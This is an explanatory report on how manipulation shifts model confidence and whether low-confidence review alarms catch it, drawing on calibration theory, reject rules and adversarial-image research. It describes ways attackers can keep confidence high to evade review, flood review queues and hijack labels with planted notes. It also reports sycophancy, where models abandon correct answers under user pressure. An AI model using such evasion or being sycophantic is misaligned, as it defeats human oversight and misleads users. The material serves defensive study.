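# How manipulation changes a model's confidence, and what that means for alarms based on confidence

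## What a model's confidence measures and how models are manipulated

In machine learning, confidence is a number that expresses how likely a model's answer is to be right. Engineers use it to decide which answers a system may act on and which a person should check first. For example, they might send a case to a doctor if a diagnostic model names a disease with confidence 0.55, but not if the confidence is 0.99. This works because models tend to have lower confidence when they are wrong. Manipulation makes this less reliable, because someone who tampers with a model's input can change both the answer and the confidence. Whether low confidence still gives a warning then depends a good deal on which confidence number engineers use and what they compare it with.

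### From scores to probabilities

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option it can choose. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose a model gives three options logits of 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63. Dividing each by 63 gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the model picks the first option. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) follow the usual practice of using the largest probability, here 0.87, as the model's confidence. This report calls it the top probability.

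Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so scaling the logits can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 0 raises the first option's probability to 0.98, and halving them lowers it to 0.67. The probabilities must also add up to one over the available options. A classifier whose only options are cat, dog and horse will therefore divide all its probability among the three when given a picture of a toaster, and one of them can get nearly all of it. A high top probability means only that one option scored far above the others, which can happen even when the input is abnormal.

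Entropy summarises the whole distribution, not just the top probability. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which gives zero when one option has all the probability and its maximum when every option has an equal share. In the example it is 0.64 bits, out of a possible 1.58. Two distributions with the same top probability can have different entropies. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have 1.37. The choice between the two measures may matter little in practice. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested both on five text classifiers under attack, and for each classifier both measures separated manipulated answers from clean ones about equally well.

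### Confidence in a word, a label or an answer

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, compares 27 ways of getting a confidence score out of a language model. They fall into three families, which measure confidence in different things. Ten use the probabilities of the model's tokens (the words or pieces of words it writes), thirteen check whether repeated answers agree, and four ask the model how sure it is.

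A language model's top probability measures its confidence in the next token. That is good enough for a multiple-choice question, where the entire answer is a single letter. It also works for what Yao and colleagues call a typed decision model, which writes no text and returns a probability for each option its caller has defined, so the number is confidence in a label. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability is spread over these wordings, so each can look doubtful even if the model would name Paris every time. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) makes the general point that token probabilities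 reflect uncertainty about how to express a claim, not about the claim itself.

Researchers often take the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities so that long answers do not look doubtful merely for being long. This average still depends on the text before the answer, so the same answer can look likely in one context and unlikely in another. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

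Self-reported confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes about its own certainty, such as "61%" or "medium". Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence alongside its answers to arithmetic problems. This kind of report is useful because it applies to the claim as a whole, however the model words it, and works for any system that produces text. But the report is also generated text, so anything else in the prompt can influence it, and it need not agree with the logits. It may not even estimate whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in four models that answer without a reasoning stage, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.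 Token probabilities, once calibrated, tracked correctness much more closely.

Agreement between samples measures confidence in a whole answer, but it takes more computation. One asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks words, and counts how often the most common answer comes up. If it appears in 6 of 10 samples, the score is 0.6, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates. Free-text answers need sorting by meaning first, or "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), then compute the entropy over meanings instead of word sequences.

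Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, because the model still scores 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aim their method only at arbitrary false answers, which change from sample to sample. A manipulation that pushes every sample in the same direction would instead produce consistent false answers. A finding about one measure of confidence is also weak evidence about another, because an attack could leave ten samples unanimous while lowering the confidence number the model writes down, or the reverse.

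### Calibration and the inputs it depends on

A confidence of 0.8 is informative only if it has a known relation to being right. Calibration is that relation. In the example of Guo and colleagues, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally, with *Ŷ* for the predicted label, *Y* for the true one and *P̂* for the confidence,

Pr(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* between 0 and 1.

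The expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Guo and colleagues found that a small image classifier of an older design had a low error, while a modern network with 110 layers was far more confident than accurate. They corrected this by dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen on data held back from training. Like halving the logits in the example above, this changes the model's confidence but not its answers.

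The probability in that formula is taken over a population of inputs, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Calibration alone therefore does not make confidence useful for finding errors. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a reviewer decide which answers to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that, in systems that act in several steps, multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give the wrong probability for the whole task. If two steps each succeed only when the same coin lands heads, a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for each step, but the product is 1/4 and the true chance that both succeed is 1/2. If the second step succeeds only on tails instead, the product is still 1/4, but the true chance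 is zero.

Calibration can also vanish when the population changes. Nakkiran and colleagues write that its definition "depends crucially on the distribution" of inputs, and the remedy of Guo and colleagues assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to fit the constant. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared methods at scale on shifted data and found that such after-the-fact corrections fell short. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) calls calibration brittle and reports that very small shifts can be enough to lose it. A shift can leave a model either overconfident or underconfident. After Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to report its confidence on additions and subtractions it mostly got wrong, it was underconfident on a different set of problems that were easier for it.

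Nakkiran and colleagues found that language models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated over the meanings of their short answers, but that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning each broke this calibration. Most assistants in use have been tuned this way and many reason step by step, so their calibration needs checking even before anyone attacks them.

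All of these shifts are accidents, but an attacker can cause one deliberately. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at confidence 0.95 and gets 950 right, so it is calibrated at that level. An attacker who works out what the other 50 have in common can send only questions of that type, and the model will then be wrong every time at confidence 0.95. The original measurement was correct, but it applies only to the original mix of questions.

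### Four kinds of manipulation

The US standards institute NIST defines an adversarial example in its glossary as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The attacker controls the input and often changes it too little for a person to notice. The attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong output, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker may want one particular wrong label or accept any.

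A jailbreak is a prompt that a model's own user writes to get around the developer's restrictions on the model's output. It succeeds when the model complies with a request it was trained to refuse.

Sycophancy doesn't require an attacker, because a sincere user with a mistaken belief is enough to trigger it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the common definition, a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs in preference to true ones. A model is counted as sycophantic when it abandons the correct answer for the user's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence deserves, within a generally useful process of revising answers. Users can also apply pressure without stating a view, for example by only asking "Are you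 sure?". *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that such pushback acts through different components of the model than a stated opinion does.

Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine instructions from a trusted party with text from an untrusted one. In indirect prompt injection, NIST's term for the form that matters most here, the attacker doesn't interact with the model but plants text in a web page, email or document that the model will read on someone else's behalf. The victim is usually the user. The attack succeeds when the model does what the attacker wanted. Yao and colleagues count a success, which they call a hijack, only if the model gives the label the attacker wanted after giving a different label for the clean text.

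A manipulation that succeeds in this sense does not always produce an error in the sense that calibration uses. A jailbroken answer can be accurate in every detail, and may be harmful because it is accurate. A model that is highly confident in such an answer is not overconfident, because its confidence estimates only the chance that the answer is correct.

### More confident than what?

Yao and colleagues use a sports news article as their running example. The model labels it Sports with a top probability of 1.00. When a planted note falsely assigns the article to another category, the model labels it World with a top probability of 0.80. Did the manipulation make the model less confident?

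The top probability fell by 0.20 compared with the same input before manipulation, but the two figures belong to different labels. The probability of World, the attacker's answer, rose from about zero to 0.80. Kim and Kang also measured how any added text can shift token probabilities, so a careful experiment would add harmless text of similar form to see how much of the change comes from the manipulation. Comparing with the same input is the right way to find out what an attack does, but an overseer watching a system at work can seldom do this because only the manipulated version arrives.

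The overseer does have a record of ordinary clean inputs. Most clean answers in these experiments had a top probability close to 1.00, so the manipulated article's 0.80 looks low by comparison. But on the three models that Yao and colleagues reached through a provider's interface, about 5% of clean answers fell below a cutoff of 0.62 to 0.70, depending on the model. A rule that sends only that share of clean traffic for review would let the manipulated article through. These low-confidence clean answers are not necessarily wrong, since the model gets some hard inputs right.

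Comparing the manipulated answer with the model's honest mistakes, the errors it makes when nobody interferes, can lead to yet another conclusion. Suppose the model's confidence in those mistakes is near 0.60. The manipulated answer, at 0.80, is well above that, so a reviewer who had learned from past errors what a doubtful answer looks like would see no reason to stop it. Confidence is lower than it was for the unmanipulated article but still high for a mistake. One researcher could truthfully report from this one article that the attack lowers confidence, and another that it makes the model confidently wrong.

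## The proposal to call for review when confidence is low

Any rule that sends doubtful answers to a person needs a cutoff. Researchers in pattern recognition worked out where to put it before language models existed. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 derived the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer and returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Many current proposals to have AI models ask for help are versions of Chow's rule.

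### Chow's reject rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing and a review costs *c*. If the top probability *p* is the true chance that the answer is right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is the cheaper choice when 1 − *p* is no more than *c*, which gives the rule:

answer if *p* ≥ 1 − *c*, and otherwise send the case for review.

Suppose a misfiled invoice costs a firm £50 to correct and a clerk's check costs £5. A check costs a tenth as much as an error, so *c* is 0.1, and a clerk should check any invoice whose top probability is under 0.9. The decision depends only on which side of the cutoff the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example that if *c* is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8, and finding out whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96 would not change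 the decision. If there are only two options and *c* is more than 0.5, the model should always answer, because the top probability is never below 0.5 and a review is therefore always too expensive to be worthwhile.

Some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) presents the general rule, which is to call for a review when the loss from reviewing is smaller than the expected loss of the best available answer. Suppose an email filter assigns a loss of 10 to letting a harmful message through, 1 to blocking a harmless one and 0.5 to a review. The model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.92. Letting the message through has an expected loss of 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.92 × 1 = 0.92. Both are more than 0.5, so a person should look at the message even though the model is 92% confident.

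Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) avoids the need to put a cost on each review, which often nobody can do. A selective classifier pairs an ordinary classifier with a second function that accepts or rejects each input. Its coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and its selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. An engineer sets the highest acceptable selective risk and looks for the selection function with the most coverage within that limit. A hospital with two reviewers might instead fix the number of cases they can review and minimize the error rate on the rest.

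Franc and colleagues proved that all three versions of the problem have the same kind of solution, which is to reject the inputs whose expected loss is above some cutoff. If a system instead answers a case with a 20% chance of error and sends one with a 10% chance for review, swapping the two reduces the expected errors without changing the reviewers' workload. The score therefore doesn't have to be a true probability, as long as it ranks inputs correctly by expected loss and engineers choose the cutoff from data.

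### What low confidence is good at finding

The evidence for the proposal is strongest for ordinary mistakes, those not caused by manipulation. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether a classifier's top probability was lower when it was wrong. They measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower top probability than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for photographs in ten categories and 0.87 for photographs in a hundred. The digit classifier's wrong answers had a misleadingly high average top probability of 0.86, but they could still be distinguished from its right answers, which usually had top probabilities even closer to 1.

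Language models also tend to be less confident when they are wrong. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86 for separating right from wrong answers by their average token log-probability, and found the signal even in a model with one billion parameters.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a working system on this tendency in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV, a typed decision model from TypeSafe AI, decides which of two answers to a question is better. If its top probability is at least 0.9, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it passes the case to GPT-6 Astra, a slower and much more expensive model from OpenAI. The team set the threshold using 96 pairs of answers and tested it on 1,610 others. The system escalated 31.5% of these, which contained 85% of JEV's errors, so JEV was wrong on about one in four of the escalated pairs and one in fifty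 of the rest. The combined system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

Confidence can also reveal an ambiguous question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds two bowls, one of them metal. In the KnowNo system, a language model writes several candidate plans, labels them with letters and gives each letter a probability. The robot acts if only one plan clears a cutoff and otherwise asks a person to choose. When an instruction fits two plans about equally well, both tend to clear the cutoff, so the robot asks for help. KnowNo reached the success rates its users specified and needed 10–24% less human help than the methods the team compared it with.

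Low confidence identifies unfamiliar inputs less consistently. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed pictures of scenes to a classifier trained to recognize only ten types of object, and its top probability separated the scenes from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of 0.95. But when they gave weblogs to a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was only 0.61. Blog prose resembles newspaper prose, so the tagger was nearly as confident on it. This matters for manipulation because an attacker may change an input only slightly. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to separate work.

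### Letting the model decide when to stop

In the systems above, software outside the model reads the score and applies the cutoff. Other researchers want the model itself to abstain. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence target *t* in the question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model that is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

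*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. This is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *t*. At a target of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points, which makes it 10 points worse than a right one. Abstaining is 1 point worse than a right answer, so it costs a tenth as much as an error.

Training can have a similar effect. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* describes fine-tuning a model to reply "I'm not sure" to the training questions on which its token probabilities had been low, so that no external check is needed later. Without such training or instructions, a model's own cutoff may be too low to be useful. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 27B tended to answer whenever its confidence was above about 0.39. Under Chow's rule, that cutoff would suit only someone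 who considers a review about 61% as bad as an error.

Agents that carry out long tasks can stop to ask the user questions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic calls training models to recognise and act on their own uncertainty "an important safety property", but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Of the stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request, but 12% were only to ask for missing passwords or access. This arrangement has no explicit threshold, so an overseer can't set the false alarm rate directly.

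### Five premises

The proposals so far deal with mistakes, ambiguity and cost, not attempts to deceive the model. Security researchers have considered the same kind of review as a defence. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a deployment that sends a safety model's low-confidence verdicts to a person. They list "confident escape" as one of the attacker's goals, meaning that the attack weakens or reverses a decision to block something while the safety model still reports high confidence.

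The case for expecting low confidence to expose manipulation can be set out as five premises:

1. A manipulated answer is wrong.
2. A model is unsure when it is wrong.
3. The model's confidence score shows that it is unsure.
4. Some threshold separates manipulated answers from clean ones at a bearable false alarm rate.
5. The manipulator cannot move the score.

Whether a manipulated answer is wrong depends on the manipulation. If a planted note makes a model file a sports article under world news, the label is wrong. But jailbroken answers can be accurate, and if enough of them are, the premise that manipulated answers tend to be wrong is false for jailbreaks. An overseer can sometimes avoid this problem by asking a different question, such as whether the request is harmful. If a second model answers that question, a jailbreak that fools it produces a wrong answer, and the second model's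 confidence is at least about whether the request is harmful.

Models are often unsure when they make honest mistakes, but they may not be unsure when an attacker causes the mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers need not come from guessing, and that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions. Li, Miao and colleagues found exceptions even without an attacker. When the worse of two answers was written more elaborately, the AUROC of JEV's confidence for finding its own errors was 0.76, against 0.84 when the styles matched. When JEV had to spot hallucinations in free text with no reference material, it was right about half the time, yet its average top probability was 0.91. The AUROC on that task was 0.50, so no threshold would have helped. Li, Miao and colleagues conclude that the method works where the first model is "competent but uncertain"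 and fails where it is "confidently misled", which is what an attacker is trying to achieve. The premise would fail for a given attack if the model were as confident in the resulting errors as in its right answers.

A model might also have an internal sign of doubt that the score doesn't show. For example, under attack, repeated samples might start to disagree while the score the alarm reads stays high. The choice of score may explain some of the differences between models. On the harder of two benchmarks, 12% of JEV's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 68% of the errors of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. JEV returns its probabilities directly, whereas Gemini had to write them out. Even a score that carries some information can be too inaccurate for a single cutoff. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives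 the best tradeoff between errors and reviews when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Even a good score needs a workable threshold, and the right threshold varies with the task. Li, Miao and colleagues calculated what share of cases their system would have to escalate to stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. The share was zero for ordinary comparisons of answers, 11% for checking answers against evidence, and 90% for hard questions in reasoning, mathematics and coding. Refuting the premise for manipulation would mean setting the false alarm rate at a level reviewers can tolerate and showing that most manipulated answers still go unflagged.

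The proposal assumes that the manipulator cannot change the confidence score. Chow's argument has no equivalent premise. It assumes that inputs and correct labels come from a fixed random process, and the rule minimises the average loss over that process. An attacker chooses the input, and the model computes both its answer and its confidence from that input, so an attacker who can change one can probably sometimes change the other. An attack that changes the answer while keeping confidence above the threshold would refute the premise. The premise is more plausible when nobody is trying to avoid the alarm. A sincere user who pushes a mistaken belief is not trying to change the model's confidence, although the pressure may raise it anyway.

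The alarm could work even if some of the first three premises were false. An accurate jailbroken answer might still have low confidence because the prompt was strange, and unfamiliar inputs often lower a model's top probability. So finding that manipulated answers are accurate, or that models are often confidently wrong, does not by itself show that the alarm is useless. The premise about the threshold must hold, though, because an alarm that misses most manipulated answers at a tolerable false alarm rate has failed, whatever the reason. And if the manipulator can change the confidence score at will, the alarm's success against one set of attacks is weak evidence that it will work against the next.

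### Why a good ranking can stop nothing

Researchers often report how well confidence separates manipulated answers from clean ones as an AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC can be high even if an alarm catches no manipulated answers, because it doesn't depend on the confidence threshold that triggers the alarm.

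Suppose 90% of a model's clean answers have a top probability of 0.99 and the other 10% are spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.79. Every manipulated answer has a top probability of 0.80. If we draw one clean and one manipulated answer at random, the manipulated one has the lower top probability 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. Now suppose reviewers can accept false alarms on 5% of clean answers. The threshold must then be about 0.645, the midpoint of the range from 0.50 to 0.79. Every manipulated answer is above that threshold, so the missed share (the share of successful manipulations that don't set off the alarm) is 100%.

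Raising the threshold doesn't help until it passes 0.80, and by then the alarm goes off on the entire low-confidence tenth of clean answers. The alarm therefore catches no manipulated answers until its false alarm rate reaches 10%, where it can catch all of them. The AUROC is the average share of manipulated answers caught over all possible false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. In this example that share is zero over the first tenth of the range and one over the rest, so the AUROC is 0.90, all of it from false alarm rates that the reviewers have ruled out.

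A different pattern can give the same AUROC and a useful alarm. Suppose 80% of manipulated answers are less confident than every clean answer, and the other 20% have the same spread of confidence as clean answers. An answer from the first group always ranks as more suspicious than a clean answer, and one from the second group does so half the time, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. At 5% false alarms, the alarm catches all of the first group and 5% of the second, or 81% in total. The AUROC alone doesn't show whether an alarm misses 19% of manipulated answers or all of them.

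Yao and colleagues found that in real systems, answers hijacked by a simple planted note usually had lower confidence than clean ones, but an alarm set to a 5% false-alarm rate still missed more than half of them. Manipulation can also cause inversion, where manipulated answers are more confident than clean ones and the AUROC falls below 0.5. A low-confidence alarm then tends to flag clean answers first.

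### How many alarms are real

The false alarm rate and the missed share still don't determine what reviewers will see, because this also depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are manipulated, and the alarm catches 40% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It goes off on 40 manipulated cases and on 5% of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 495. Of the 535 alarms, 40 are real, or about 7.5%. In general, if a share *π* of cases is manipulated, the alarm catches a share *d* of those and the false alarm rate is *f*, then

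share of alarms that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

| Manipulated cases in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 47% |
| 100 | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 4 | about 500 | 0.8% |

With 100 manipulated cases, a reviewer sees about twelve clean cases for each manipulated one and still has to recognise the manipulation. The other 60 manipulated cases never reach the reviewer. Reviewing the clean cases has some value, since low-confidence answers are more likely to contain honest mistakes. But if the only aim is to catch manipulation, the 535 reviews prevent at most 40 errors. By Chow's accounting, they are worthwhile only if an error is more than 13 times as bad as a review.

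The AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how many cases are manipulated. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported a second measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real. Their digit classifier was wrong on only 1.7% of inputs. Its AUROC for finding those errors was 0.97, but precision averaged about 0.48 across the possible thresholds.

An attacker can also interfere with review by pushing ordinary traffic towards it, even if no harmful case gets through. This fills the queue with harmless cases and leaves reviewers less time for the rest. Li, Huang and colleagues include this among their attacker's goals. In the example above, 500 extra alarms on harmless cases would nearly double the workload and reduce the share of real alarms to under 4%.

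### What conformal guarantees cover

Conformal prediction methods choose thresholds with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. They may therefore seem to avoid these difficulties.

To set their alarm, Yao and colleagues collected the model's confidence on 100 clean articles and placed the threshold at the fifth-lowest value. A new clean article is a 101st draw from the same source, so its confidence is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The alarm goes off only if it takes one of the lowest five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/101, or just under 5%. This is an average over the sets of 100 articles they might have drawn, and the rate for a particular set can be higher.

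The argument depends on the new input being exchangeable with the calibration inputs, which means that every ordering of the 101 inputs is equally likely. This is true of independent draws from one source, but not of a manipulated article, because the attacker wrote part of it to change the model's answer. The guarantee still holds for the clean articles, so an attack elsewhere does not raise their false alarm rate. It does not limit the missed share, which could be 100% even while the guarantee holds.

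KnowNo's guarantee is more ambitious because it concerns success at the task. For 400 example scenarios, Ren and colleagues recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct plan. They chose a cutoff low enough that, in a new scenario, the correct plan would clear it with the probability the user asked for, such as 85%. If several plans clear the cutoff, a person picks the correct one. The robot therefore completes the task at least 85% of the time, as long as the person chooses correctly and new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples.

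Manipulation can break this guarantee. If someone alters a scenario so that the model gives a harmful plan a probability of 0.95, the correct plan can have at most 0.05. When the cutoff lies between the two, only the harmful plan exceeds the cutoff, and the robot acts without asking for review.

Even a robot's own actions can undermine the basic version of the method, because each step changes the situations that come next. Ren and colleagues solved this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, scoring each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave the correct plan at any step. That works because whole sequences can still be independent draws from one distribution. Adding known attacks to the calibration data would extend the guarantee only to new attacks from the same distribution as the old ones. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and targets it, can choose an attack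 after the engineers have fixed the threshold.

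## Adversarial images and why optimisation can produce confident errors

Much of what researchers know about manipulation and confidence comes from image classifiers, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly and measure exactly how the probabilities change. In some experiments, the model gave the wrong answer only a slightly higher probability than the right one, and in others it gave the wrong answer a probability near 1. Much of this difference arose because the attackers stopped optimising at different points.

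### The first adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried. People couldn't see the difference between the altered photographs and the originals, but AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of the altered ones "ostrich". The changes had to be specific. Networks labelled none of the adversarial handwritten digits correctly, but still got about half right when the digits were altered with random noise about sixteen times as strong as the adversarial changes, which made them hard for a person to read. Some of the adversarial images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker doesn't always need access to the network they want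 to fool.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that manipulating an image can raise a network's confidence as well as change its label. In their best-known example, a network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with a probability of 57.7% (the figure given in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the picture). Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by no more than the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3%. An alarm that sent every answer below 90% for review would have stopped the correct label and let the wrong one through.

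The panda is only one image, but average confidence on altered images was also high. A network for handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, got 87% wrong, with an average confidence of 96.6%. A much simpler digit classifier got nearly all the altered digits wrong, with a lower average confidence of 79.3%. These averages cover only altered images, so they don't show whether the errors were more confident than correct answers on clean images.

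In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an automated search, without any real photograph, to find images that a network would classify as confidently as possible, whatever the images looked like. For a digit classifier, the search soon produced patterns resembling television static with a median top probability of 99.99%. On a network trained on photographs in 1,000 categories, the median for static was only 21.59%, though the search reached 99% in 45 categories. Images with regular, repeating patterns had a median of 88.11% on the same network, about the same as for natural photographs.

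The lowest scores were for dogs and cats, which have many similar breeds among the 1,000 categories. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an image which scores high for one breed may also score high for similar breeds, and softmax then divides the probability among them. They also added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class, but each new search still found images that fooled the retrained digit classifier.

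### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the number of pixels. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, the weights have an average size *m*, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. If every change is in the direction that raises the logit, the logit grows by

ε × *m* × *n*.

The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the total grows with the number of pixels.

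Suppose a classifier has two options and its input has 1,000 pixels. The wrong option's logit is 1 below the right one's, so softmax gives it a probability of 27%. Each pixel's weight in the wrong option's logit has a size of 0.1, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises that logit. Each pixel adds only 0.005, but together they add 5. If the right option's logit stays the same, the wrong option is now 4 ahead and has a probability of 98%.

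Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect. About half the pixels would raise the logit and half would lower it, so the typical net change would be only 0.16 (0.005 times the square root of 1,000). The wrong option's probability would usually stay between about 24% and 30%. This is why a network can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a much smaller change that someone has computed to mislead it.

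Softmax makes the resulting error confident, because adding 5 to one logit multiplies that option's odds by *e*⁵, or about 148. An attacker who can raise a logit by a few points can therefore make an unlikely label nearly certain.

Researchers dispute whether this is why deep networks are vulnerable. The explanation assumes that a network behaves almost linearly around a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were significantly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption. The arithmetic still holds for a truly linear classifier, and attacks derived from it work on deep networks. Both sides of the dispute can accept that many tiny changes can add up to a large change in a logit, which is the important part for an alarm.

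### Confidence far from the training data

High confidence in meaningless images has a further cause in the way many networks are built. Their basic component is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input *x*, multiplying all its values by a large enough number α brings the top probability of such a network as close to 1 as one likes:

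maxₖ *p*ₖ(α*x*) → 1 as α → ∞.

The proof first shows that the network behaves like a linear function once α is large enough. Each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none switches, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network with finitely many units has finitely many on-off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. As α grows, the input moves along a straight line, so it can cross only finitely many regions and must stay in the last one.

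In that last region, the gap between the highest logit and any other has the form *s*α + *b*, where *s* and *b* are constants. Unless two options respond to the input in exactly the same way, *s* is positive for every gap, so all the gaps grow without limit as α increases. With two options, *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, the top probability is 73% when α is 2, 99.3% when α is 10 and 99.995% when α is 20.

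Dividing all the logits by a constant, the usual correction for overconfidence, only makes the gap grow more slowly. Hein and colleagues add that a reject option will not detect these inputs either. They also show that the problem depends on the network's design. A radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from the training examples, gives every option nearly the same probability when the input is far enough from all those examples.

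The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, since pixel values have a maximum and adversarial examples are usually close to a real photograph. But the effect also occurs within the valid pixel range. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident in it, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the values to the valid range, the classifier still gave 99.9% of these images a top probability above 95%.

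### Where the attacker stops

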